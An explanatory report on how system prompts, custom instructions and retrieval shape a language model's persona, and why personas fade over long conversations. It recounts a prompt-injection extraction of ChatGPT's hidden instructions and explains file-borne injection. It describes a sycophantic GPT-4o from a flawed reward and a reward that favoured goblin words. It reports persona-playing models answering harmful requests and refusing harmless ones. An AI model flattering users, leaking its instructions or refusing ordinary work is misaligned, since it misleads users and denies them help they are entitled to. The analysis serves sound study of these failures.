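# Steering a language model's persona with custom instructions and retrieval-augmented generation

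## How instructions and retrieved text reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a given text continues. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A model's persona is the character a user meets in the chat, including its voice, claimed background, attitudes and values. Developers and users can change the persona without retraining the model by writing instructions that precede the conversation. They can also store documents about a character, an identity or a user and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from the documents and places them in the prompt. Both methods act only through text, and it is an open question how far text can give a model character traits, dispositions such as candour or warmth that show across situations and are more than a style of wording.

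### One long text

A language model receives a chat as a single document, though the screen shows an exchange between two parties. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example, a transcript with labels for the human and the assistant that ends just after the assistant's label. The model continues the transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the chat software displays the continuation as the reply.

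Current formats have more parts, as in the one OpenAI has published for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The text opens with a system message, which gives the model's identity as ChatGPT, the date, and how much reasoning to do. A developer message follows, containing a description of the available tools and what most people would call the system prompt ("Use a friendly tone", in OpenAI's example). The user's question, about the weather in San Francisco, comes next. The model first generates a request to a weather tool. The software runs the tool, appends the output (sunny, 20 degrees) and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The prompt is one string of tokens, with markers separating the messages. OpenAI tells developers who want a different identity to write it in the developer message and leave the ChatGPT line in the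 system message unchanged, so the prompt then contains two identities.

Consumer products add text that the user never sees. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared two successive versions and found new style rules, including one against the words "genuinely" and "honestly". When he asked the model about a tool that the published prompt does not mention, the reply described detailed rules for the tool and placed them in further blocks after the core prompt, alongside notes on memory, past chats and web search. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms that there are other versions it does not publish.

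Custom instructions, which are a user's standing preferences, enter the same text. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as covering what ChatGPT should know about the user and how it should respond. Developers train models to give some parts of the text more authority than others, but the model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account when it writes its next word. A single chat seldom comes close to that limit. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds on seven models. The longest dialogue reached 110,000 tokens, and the models' windows ranged from 131,000 to a million.

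### The reply as a conditional distribution

Luz de Araujo and colleagues write the response in round t as a function of the persona text p, the dialogue so far and the new message, computed with fixed parameters θ. A model usually draws its tokens at random from a probability distribution, and a product adds more ingredients than a persona text, so a fuller expression is

P(rₜ | s, c, dₜ, hₜ₋₁, uₜ ; θ)

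Here rₜ is the reply, s the system prompt, c the custom instructions, dₜ the passages that the software retrieved for this message, hₜ₋₁ the earlier turns and uₜ the new message. The weights θ are the numbers that training has fixed. If x stands for everything between the bar and the semicolon, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(r | x ; θ) = P(r₁ | x ; θ) × P(r₂ | x, r₁ ; θ) × P(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂ ; θ) × …

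A persona instruction changes only x. With "Talk like a pirate" in x, pirate words become more likely at every step, and each one the model writes makes the next more likely. Text in x can also make a model trained only to predict text act as a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues recall that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

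Since θ keeps no trace of the conversation, the persona text must be in x for every reply. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to the model as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history each time, and lets them include assistant turns that Claude didn't write. Anthropic is also testing a service that stores the conversation between requests, for minutes rather than days. Developers using it don't have to resend the text, but the model still has to process it.

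OpenAI warns that its instructions parameter applies only to the current request, so a developer who sends the instructions only once can lose the persona. Suppose a program sends "Talk like a pirate" with a first question about JavaScript, lets OpenAI carry the conversation forward, and sends the second question without the instruction. The instruction is then absent from the context, although the model may well keep talking like a pirate because its first reply is still there.

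Prompting does not change a model's weights, so the same model can answer one customer as a pirate and another as a bank clerk at the same time. A new conversation without the pirate instruction starts from the model's original character.

### Retrieval step by step

RAG began as a way to answer factual questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) distinguished parametric memory, the knowledge stored in a model's weights during training, from non-parametric memory, a searchable index of text outside the model. People can inspect and replace the index. The one in the paper held 21 million passages from Wikipedia as of December 2018. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, each pair containing one written with retrieval and one without. They judged the question written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs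 and the other more factual in 7.1%.

Applied to a persona, the common procedure runs as follows:

1. Software cuts the documents about the character into chunks. Lewis and colleagues used 100 words per chunk.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, its embedding, such that texts of similar meaning get similar lists.
3. When a message arrives, the embedding model does the same to the message, now called the query.
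4. The software scores every chunk against the query, usually by cosine similarity: cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|). The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
5. It pastes the k highest-scoring chunks into the prompt, and the model answers.

Lewis and colleagues instead ranked passages by the inner product q · c, without dividing by the vectors' lengths. They also trained the query encoder and the answering model together, which changed the weights of both. Their model computed the probability of an answer y to an input x separately for each passage z, rather than from one prompt containing all the passages. It then multiplied each result by the passage's retrieval probability and added them up: p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z). Retrieval for personas usually searches for passages and pastes them into the prompt without changing any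 weights.

An invented example shows the arithmetic for Ines, a ship's purser whose character file has three chunks. The embeddings in this example have four numbers each, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. The query "What did your father do?" has the embedding (3, 0, 1, 0), "Would you cover for a friend who stole?" has (1, 3, 0, 3), and "Which programming language should I learn first?" has (0, 1, 2, 6).

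| Chunk | Embedding | Father | Friend who stole | Programming |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A. Ines grew up in a port town, where her father repaired clocks. | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| B. Offered money to alter a passenger list, Ines refused and reported it. | (1, 4, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| C. Ines drinks her coffee black and never speaks before breakfast. | (0, 1, 4, 0) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

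For the first query and chunk A, the inner product is 3 × 4 = 12 and the vector lengths are √10 and √17, so the cosine similarity is 12 / (√10 × √17) ≈ 0.92. With k = 2, the software pastes chunks A and C into the prompt. Chunk A contains the answer, and including C does no harm.

The file contains nothing about programming languages, but the system still retrieves the two highest-ranked passages, so the model receives the coffee passage and the passenger list. If a developer set a minimum score of, say, 0.5, the prompt would contain no passages, and the model would answer from its weights and the standing instructions.

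Park, Han and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*. They asked a model playing Tanjiro Kamado, a hero of Japanese comics, whether he was comfortable starting a conversation with someone he was interested in. Plain retrieval returned a passage about his favourite food, which he pretends not to want while his nostrils flare. The model used the food and the flaring nostrils in an invented account of how he approaches people. A model can sometimes fill such a gap correctly from its weights, but not reliably. Lewis and colleagues measured 11.8% accuracy on one set of factual questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

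Developers could often paste in the whole file instead of retrieving parts of it. Park and colleagues' collection has 976,000 written characters on fifteen fictional figures, and the roughly 65,000 for each figure would fit into many current context windows. Developers use retrieval because processing the whole file for every message costs more and because models still have trouble with very long inputs.

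### Facts, style and dispositions

Persona text can supply facts, dispositions and style, and a method that works for one may not work for another. Park and colleagues define a character by six attributes. Four are mostly facts (past activity, demographic information, skills and social relationships), and two are dispositions (beliefs and values, and psychological traits). Their list doesn't treat style as a separate attribute, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues score it separately from knowledge when they measure persona fidelity, which is how closely answers match the assigned persona.

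Facts are the easiest to supply. The clock repairer is in chunk A, the question about him resembles that chunk, and anyone can check the reply against the file. Style instructions concern wording, so they apply to nearly every sentence. A model can follow Anthropic's rule against "honestly", for example, without searching for or inferring anything.

Dispositions are harder to convey, because no file lists every situation in which they should show. A prompt can name the trait ("Ines is honest"), which leaves the model to work out what honesty requires in the case at hand. It can also give episodes. Chunk B describes how Ines responded to a bribe, but the question about the friend concerns a conflict between honesty and loyalty, so the model has to infer the answer from the passage. Retrieval may also miss a relevant episode, because it ranks passages by similarity to the query and the episode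 may look nothing like the question. For example, Park and colleagues give the questionnaire item "My living and work spaces are clean and organized". A character's file may contain no passage about tidiness but still include many scenes that show how conscientious she is.

### The default persona

A language model presents a character even when nobody supplies persona text. Marks and colleagues explain this by the order of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a vast body of text, which requires it to simulate the many people and characters who appear there. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant by refining one character, the helpful Assistant of the chat transcript, which becomes the default persona. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully this explains an assistant's behaviour, but the model has a default persona even if the explanation is incomplete.

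In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the default persona inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering, for each role. The roles differed most along a direction running from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default persona was only 0.03 from the assistant-like end, while on the other leading directions it was well inside the range. Unsteered models given roles near that end, such as lawyer, typically adopted them but still called themselves an AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards this region but "only loosely tethers" it there. The models had 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the default may be more stable in larger ones.

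Persona text therefore competes with the character the model already has. If that character is already candid, a candid reply from Ines is no evidence that her file had any effect, so an experiment needs a baseline from the same model without the persona text.

Activation steering can change a persona without changing the prompt. It adds a direction, a list of numbers associated with a trait, to the model's activations while it runs. When Lu and colleagues used it to push models slightly away from the assistant persona, the models took on other identities more readily.

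Character training changes the model's parameters θ, so that chosen traits become part of the default persona. Lambert recounts in a lecture that Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 to give the model traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness.

### Four tests of a stable trait

A single reply in character is weak evidence of a trait. If a prompt describes Ines as candid, for example, one candid reply does not establish that she is. This report therefore compares its cases using four provisional tests that require more evidence, though these are not an established standard in the field.

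- *Does the trait last through a conversation?* In the notation above, t grows and the persona text becomes a smaller and smaller share of x. Ines should be as candid in the fiftieth reply as in the first.
- *Does it carry over to topics that the persona text does not mention?* Her file covers passenger lists. A user who shows her a weak poem should get a frank opinion too.
- *Does it show in choices as well as words?* A model can describe itself as candid in a questionnaire and, when it works with tools, leave its own mistake out of the report it files.
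- *Does it withstand pressure to drop it?* The user may plead for praise, argue that candour is cruel, or order the model to stop being Ines.

A persona that passes one test can still fail another. For example, a pirate accent may last for a hundred replies without affecting a single decision. Pressure from the user is a particularly difficult test for a prompted persona, because the user's objections enter the same text as the description of Ines and come after it.

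## ChatGPT's custom instructions and personality settings

OpenAI introduced custom instructions on 20 July 2023, at first as a trial for paying subscribers outside the UK and the EU. Users had complained about starting every conversation afresh, so the feature let them state their preferences once. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) gives the examples of a teacher who would no longer have to repeat that she taught third-grade science and a shopper who would get quantities for a family of six. OpenAI warned that the model might not always follow the instructions, or might apply them where the user had not intended.

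None of those examples concerns ChatGPT's own character. Ready-made personas came two years later. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised a choice of default personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. The first four, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, arrived with GPT-5 that August. The later stages, with dates from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, were these:

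| Date | Change |
| :--- | :--- |
| 15 September 2025 | OpenAI puts personalities, custom instructions and memory together in the main settings. |
| 7 November 2025 | Changes to a personality or to custom instructions take effect in existing chats as well as new ones. |
| 12 November 2025 | The menu becomes Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy. |
| 19 December 2025 | Users can turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists up or down. |
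| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI makes the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. |
| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI withdraws Nerdy and moves its users to the default. |
| 15 July 2026 | The limit on custom instructions rises from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on most paid plans. |
| 27 August 2026 | Users can choose whether a temporary chat follows their custom instructions. |

The new limit leaves room for a character sketch of roughly 800 words. Users on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, are still limited to 1,500 characters, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. People can also write instructions for a custom GPT, a separate version of ChatGPT with its own purpose. In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to replace custom GPTs with plugins, which can combine reusable instructions with connected apps.

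### Tone and substance

On its help page about personalities, OpenAI defines a personality as the style and tone of ChatGPT's replies. Choosing one does not change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules apply. It also has little effect on things the user asks ChatGPT to produce. For example, someone who selects Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs should get working code without the chattiness.

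The warmth control is narrower still, and mostly affects wording. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning warmth down makes the tone more neutral but keeps the reply's length and completeness. Two sample replies about job interviews both recommend practising answers, but only the warm one opens with encouragement. A warm person would also behave differently, for example by noticing that the applicant is frightened and asking about it.

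Tone and substance are harder to separate in OpenAI's sample replies for the named personalities. When a user wonders whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Default replies "maybe", Efficient "possible but limited" and Candid "not really". When a user worries about a message that has gone unanswered for an hour, Friendly, Professional and Candid all reply that the user is probably overthinking it, while Efficient replies that an hour of silence doesn't support any conclusion. These samples don't measure how the personalities differ, because OpenAI chose them as illustrations and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. But a user who picks a tone may also get a slightly different verdict.

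A personality is also easy to override, either with a saved memory that the user prefers serious replies or with instructions typed during the chat. These settings therefore fail, by design, the fourth test from the previous section, which is whether a trait withstands pressure to drop it. If someone with Candid selected asks for nothing but praise, that request should override the setting. Any frankness that remains comes from the default persona and the rules behind it.

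### From the menu to the model

The user's choice reaches the model as text. Willison (2023) reports in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* that on the day custom instructions launched, a developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal how they worked. The software placed the user's text in the system prompt, preceded by a notice that the user had provided it. According to the notice, the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, and the model should consider how closely each request was related to it before answering. OpenAI was evidently worried that the model would apply the profile to unrelated requests, for example by giving a third-grade teacher third-grade-level answers to everything.

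A named personality is persona text that OpenAI has written in advance. The company later published part of the system prompt for Nerdy, which described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent's personality* compares the personality menu to the personality instructions that developers write in their own system or developer prompts. The default persona also depends partly on such text. The release notes list the January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant as a "Personality System Prompt Update".

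Since November 2025, changes to the settings have applied to chats already under way. In the notation of the previous section, the software can replace s or c between replies, while the earlier replies stay in h. If a user switches from Cynical to Professional halfway through a chat, the model receives an explicit instruction to be professional, but the text it continues still includes its earlier sarcastic replies.

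Training affects how strongly a model responds to these settings. OpenAI uses information from people's custom instructions to teach its models to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it". In November 2025, it reported that the GPT-5.1 models followed custom instructions and style preferences more reliably, but it gave no figure. A user can roughly check the settings' effect by asking the same question in a temporary chat, which leaves out custom instructions and memory unless the user turns personalisation on.

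### Whose instruction counts

Instructions will sometimes conflict when several parties write into one prompt. OpenAI sets out how its models should handle this in the Model Spec, a public document on intended behaviour. Its core is a chain of command that gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. The December 2025 edition has four main levels, which UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists as root, system, developer and user.

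- *Root* rules are part of the spec itself, and no message can change them.
- *System* rules also come from OpenAI. The company can adjust them through system messages, but developers and users cannot.
- *Developer* instructions come from whoever builds a product on the model.
- *User* instructions come from the person in the chat.

Guidelines rank below the user's instructions. They are defaults that apply until someone asks for something else, and they include much of ChatGPT's ordinary manner. Untrusted text ranks last. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the same order for the lower levels of an earlier edition, which had a single "platform" level at the top.

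A custom instruction expresses the user's wishes even if the software places it in the system prompt, so it should carry a user's authority. That is enough to change ChatGPT's tone, the length of its replies, or the character it plays, such as a pirate. But if the developer of a bank's app has required formal language, that requirement overrides the user's request for a pirate.

Some limits apply to every persona. Under the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to obey users and developers except when a request falls into specific categories, such as instructions for self-harm, that call for refusal or a safe partial answer. Giving the model the persona of a doctor without rules doesn't exempt a request, because a persona has no more authority than the person who wrote it.

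Honesty is a harder case. Suppose a user saves the custom instruction "Always agree with me" and later writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model can't simply follow both the instruction and the spec, which includes honesty among its principles and explicitly discourages sycophancy. The ranking alone doesn't determine which it should follow, because in the 2025 editions OpenAI set the rule against lying at user level, where an explicit instruction from the user, a developer or OpenAI can override it.

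"Always agree with me" is more sensibly read as an instruction about manner than as explicit permission to lie. People who write it probably want less quibbling, and few of them want false beliefs about astronomy. The model should hold back criticism that nobody asked for but still mention, politely, that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon. If the user had written "For a comedy sketch, agree with everything I say, however wrong", the model would clearly have permission to agree that the Wall is visible. Even then, it should not assure someone who is about to take a dangerous dose of medicine that the dose is safe, since the limits on harmful replies rank above the user's wishes.

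### A persona found in a file

Under the Model Spec, text from files, web pages and tools has no authority by default. This rule is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or email that it will read. The model should treat such instructions as information about what the page or email contains.

The same rule applies to a persona. Suppose a user uploads the file on Ines, the ship's purser, with a new first line, "You are Ines. Answer bluntly." If the user asks for a summary, the model should report that the file describes a blunt purser and keep its own manner. If the user writes "Answer as the character in the attached file", the user has given the file authority, and the model should answer as Ines. Users can pass on only the authority they have, so an instruction in the file to ignore safety rules would carry no more weight than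 if the user had typed it.

In retrieval-augmented generation, retrieved passages about a character are therefore information, and the model should adopt the character only if an instruction tells it to. The developer of a role-playing app needs to add a sentence such as "Play the character whose records appear below" to the standing instructions. Without it, a model that follows the spec can answer questions about Ines's father and still sound like ChatGPT.

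The separation is imperfect in practice, because even a passage without authority affects the probabilities of the next words. Several pages of Ines's blunt dialogue might well make a summary blunter than it should be, even if it was supposed to be neutral.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The chain of command governs how a model should respond to text, but it does not by itself determine the character that training produces. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o unintentionally made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

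The sycophancy came from post-training, in which OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning to make replies that score well on its reward signals more likely. The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably amplified the shift. In its first post-mortem, published on 29 April, OpenAI described the mistake more simply as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

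OpenAI's tests before the launch had not caught the sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It had extensively tested whether its models respected the order of authority among instructions, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. A model can do well on the instruction tests and still flatter users, because it can praise a bad plan even when no instructions conflict.

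The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

A new system prompt changes s in the formula but leaves the weights θ unchanged, including any effects of the thumbs-up reward. The rollback replaced θ. It took longer than changing the prompt, and it also removed the rest of the update, including any improvements OpenAI wanted to keep.

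The evidence does not establish whether the edited system prompt fixed GPT-4o's flattery or whether fixing it required new weights. The rollback started within a day of the edit, and neither post-mortem includes a measurement of GPT-4o's replies under the edited prompt. The edit may have worked quite well, because OpenAI had good reason to return to a trusted older version whatever the prompt achieved. OpenAI does seem to have regarded the edit as a stopgap, since it expected the edit to remove much of the harm but not all of it, and later listed changes to both training and system prompts among its remedies.

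### Goblins in the default persona

Another episode gives better evidence because OpenAI published figures for it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By the time of GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

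The Nerdy prompt's call for playful language explains only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models to play the personality, using a reward signal for nerdy replies. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers examined, the reward tended to score replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other replies to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased in nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's own replies then went into later training data, which reinforced the habit.

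So a personality that users could switch on and off had affected the default persona. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

OpenAI then added a line to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The line appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI did not publish a count of goblin mentions before and after the change, so the strength of the effect is unknown. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want to "let the creatures run free". The instruction could suppress the habit only while it was in the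 prompt. To remove the habit from later models, OpenAI dropped the reward that had favoured it and filtered creature words out of the training data.

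## Why prompted personas fade in long conversations

A persona can fade even while its instruction stays in the prompt. If a developer tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate, the software sends that instruction with every message, yet the fortieth reply may sound like an ordinary assistant. Researchers call this persona drift. It is the most direct obstacle to passing the first of the four tests, whether a trait lasts.

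### Eight rounds between two chatbots

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures drift without human judges by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and opened with a question such as "What's your take on celebrity culture?" The other was the agent being tested. Each conversation ran for eight rounds, with one message from each side per round.

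To check whether the agent was still following its system prompt in round five, for example, the researchers replaced the user's fifth message with a fixed probe question and had the agent answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the probe asked what the agent would do in London as a tourist, and the score was the probability that the answer was in French, as estimated by language-detection software. For a prompt that required the agent to be joyful at all times, the probe asked about its most disappointing experience, and the program measured how positive the reply sounded. The probes never became part of the conversation, so they could not affect later rounds.

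The researchers wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, covering multiple-choice answers, the agent's character, answer format, facts to remember and the language to use. They averaged scores over 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, followed its prompt less and less over the eight rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better, but its score fell by 10%.

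The agent also gradually adopted its partner's instruction. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the agent the partner's probe question. For instance, they asked an agent with the French prompt about its most disappointing experience. The agent's scores on the partner's instruction rose as the conversation went on, although it had never received that instruction, only messages from a chatbot following it. In the notation of the first section, the history h added a second persona to the prompt. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had no system prompt, and concluded that a competing instruction was not the source of the drift.

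Both models are now several generations old, and only one of the five kinds of prompt concerned character. An agent that stops speaking French has lost a rule about wording, which may not fade the way a character trait does. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out another weakness in the set-up: because two models talk to each other, the effect of a long conversation is mixed up with the models' effect on each other.

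### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the models were giving the system prompt less weight as the conversation grew. Current language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier tokens. At each step, every attention head (one of many small units that do this work) distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. If α(t, i) is the weight on token i at step t, and the system prompt occupies the first n tokens, the prompt's share is

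π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, n)

If an attention head spread its weight evenly, a system prompt of n tokens would get n / t of the attention in a text of t tokens. A 200-token prompt would get 10% in a 2,000-token text and 1% in a 20,000-token text. Its share would shrink with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

The measurements showed a different pattern. Li and colleagues tracked π(t) through twelve conversations with LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the drift experiment, and plotted it for one attention head. π(t) stayed almost constant while the agent was writing a reply, but dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's message was added. Text the agent didn't write therefore seems to matter more than length alone.

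Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, worked out for a simplified transformer. The model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the tokens of the system prompt lie within a narrow cone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the tokens the model generates stay in or close to that cone, which would explain the plateaus. A user's tokens can point outside the cone and widen it, which would explain the drops. If the user's tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after a little more than four tokens per dimension, or over 32,000 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 8,192 dimensions. Real messages are not random, and the drift appeared within eight rounds, so the proof illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't predict how fast a persona fades.

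Li and colleagues call their observation "merely the co-occurrence" of attention decay and drift. As conversations went on, attention to the prompt and adherence to it both fell, but other things changed too. For example, the history filled up with the partner's style and the agent's own lapses. The two measurements also came from models of different sizes. A test of cause would have to change only the attention. One of the remedies below comes close to doing this, and it does reduce drift. But extra attention might strengthen a prompt whatever had weakened it, so this result doesn't prove that attention decay causes drift.

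### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues replaced the chatbot partner with fixed lists of user messages. They released the study in December 2025 and published it in the proceedings of a conference in Rabat the following March. They tested seven models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. The system prompt contained a paragraph about the character and instructions to stay in the role and not reveal that the model was an AI. As a baseline, each model also went through the same dialogues with no persona.

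There were two lists of 102 messages. The persona-directed list was an interview, with questions about childhood, favourite books and fears. The goal-oriented list came from a collection of real requests to chatbots, including ones about a shortbread recipe, a four-day trip to Lyon and the history of the Panama Canal.

The researchers cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no dialogue to the whole of it, and put the same test questions to the model after each piece. They did this because holding a fresh 100-round conversation for every question would have cost too much. Any change in the answers must come from the preceding dialogue. Another language model graded most of the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 250. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.96 on whether the model had refused a request and 0.12 on which of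 two answers to a general task was better. Disagreements about the better answer often arose because both were equally good or equally bad.

The grading model also rated the persona fidelity of replies within the dialogues, judging knowledge of the character's background, style, and staying in the role. All three ratings declined. The decline was significant from round 7 onwards in goal-oriented dialogues, with no recovery, but only in the final rounds of interviews. The early decline matters more in practice because, according to Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

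The researchers interviewed the models with questions based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). As the dialogues grew longer, the scores moved away from the character's reference values and towards those each model had without a persona.

Playing a character made the models worse at other tasks. On IFBench, which tests instruction following with constraints that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions, models with a persona were less accurate than the baseline at most points in the conversations. Their accuracy declined steadily in goal-oriented dialogues but showed no clear trend in interviews. On general tasks, models with a persona started below the baseline and caught up as the persona faded, although this result depends on the grades that agreed poorly with the human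 grader's.

*Refusals.* The models also received harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start of a dialogue, models with a persona answered more of the harmful requests than the baseline did, but also refused more of the harmless ones. They refused more harmful requests as the dialogues grew longer. Gemma, playing Lestat, began to explain how to kill someone painfully when there was no earlier dialogue, but refused after 102 rounds. Refusals of harmless requests rose during interviews and fell in goal-oriented dialogues. Some of these refusals were in character. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, would not give Minnie Mouse's address because she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

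### Back to the default persona

In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments, fading personas mostly gave way to the model's default persona, not to the other speaker's manner as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Personality scores, refusals of harmful requests and vocabulary all moved toward the default. To compare vocabulary, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program that finds sets of words distinguishing two groups of texts, in this case replies with and without a persona. With no earlier dialogue, Gemini's replies as Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, stood out for "Magnificent" and for "Gaston" together with "fights", while its replies without a persona contained "As an AI". Over the dialogues, patterns typical of the characters became rarer and patterns typical of the baseline more common. After the full dialogue, the program found 41% fewer patterns distinguishing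 the two groups.

Sometimes the persona drops abruptly. Late in an interview, Gemma, playing Lestat, refused to explain what kind of drug crack is, on the grounds that it was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". The refusal broke character, and it was also a worse answer than the assistant would usually give, since the question is harmless.

A full context window cannot explain these results, because every dialogue fit inside its model's window and the software never had to drop the persona description. The models may still have used the description poorly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the description's effect until the model reverts to its trained habits. This explanation is close to the attention-decay hypothesis, and their experiment doesn't test it either.

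Larger models lost less of the persona between the first round and the last, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The default persona can drift too. Lu and colleagues saw this in long conversations about philosophy and therapy. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw it in coding sessions, where Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

Measuring how long a trait lasts therefore also requires a baseline. Ines, the ship's purser from the first section, would probably still be honest after a hundred rounds even if her prompt had lost all effect, so her bluntness is the better test. Returning to the default also causes practical problems, as in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' example of a Socratic tutor. The tutor is supposed to ask questions and withhold the solution, but an assistant supplies it by default. A student might then get correct answers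 without learning to work them out.

### Interviews and tasks

A persona fades faster when the user asks for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviews it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that tasks lead the model to focus on doing them well, while an interview keeps it in the role. The formula from the first section suggests how this could happen. After fifty interview questions, the history h contains fifty answers in Lestat's voice, which serve as further examples of how to continue. After fifty tasks, it contains itineraries and lists of ingredients with only a little of that voice. The gap remains when the researchers compare dialogues with the same number of tokens, so longer replies don't explain it.

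But some of the gap probably comes from how it was measured. The grading model rated the replies in the dialogue itself, and a question about shortbread gives a model playing a vampire less chance to show the persona than a question about his childhood. Other comparisons used the same test questions after both kinds of dialogue. Answers about the character's own life and expertise got worse after both, with no significant difference. On the personality interview, models were closer to the baseline after task-focused dialogue. So task-focused conversation seems to weaken the persona itself, but by less than the ratings of the replies suggest.

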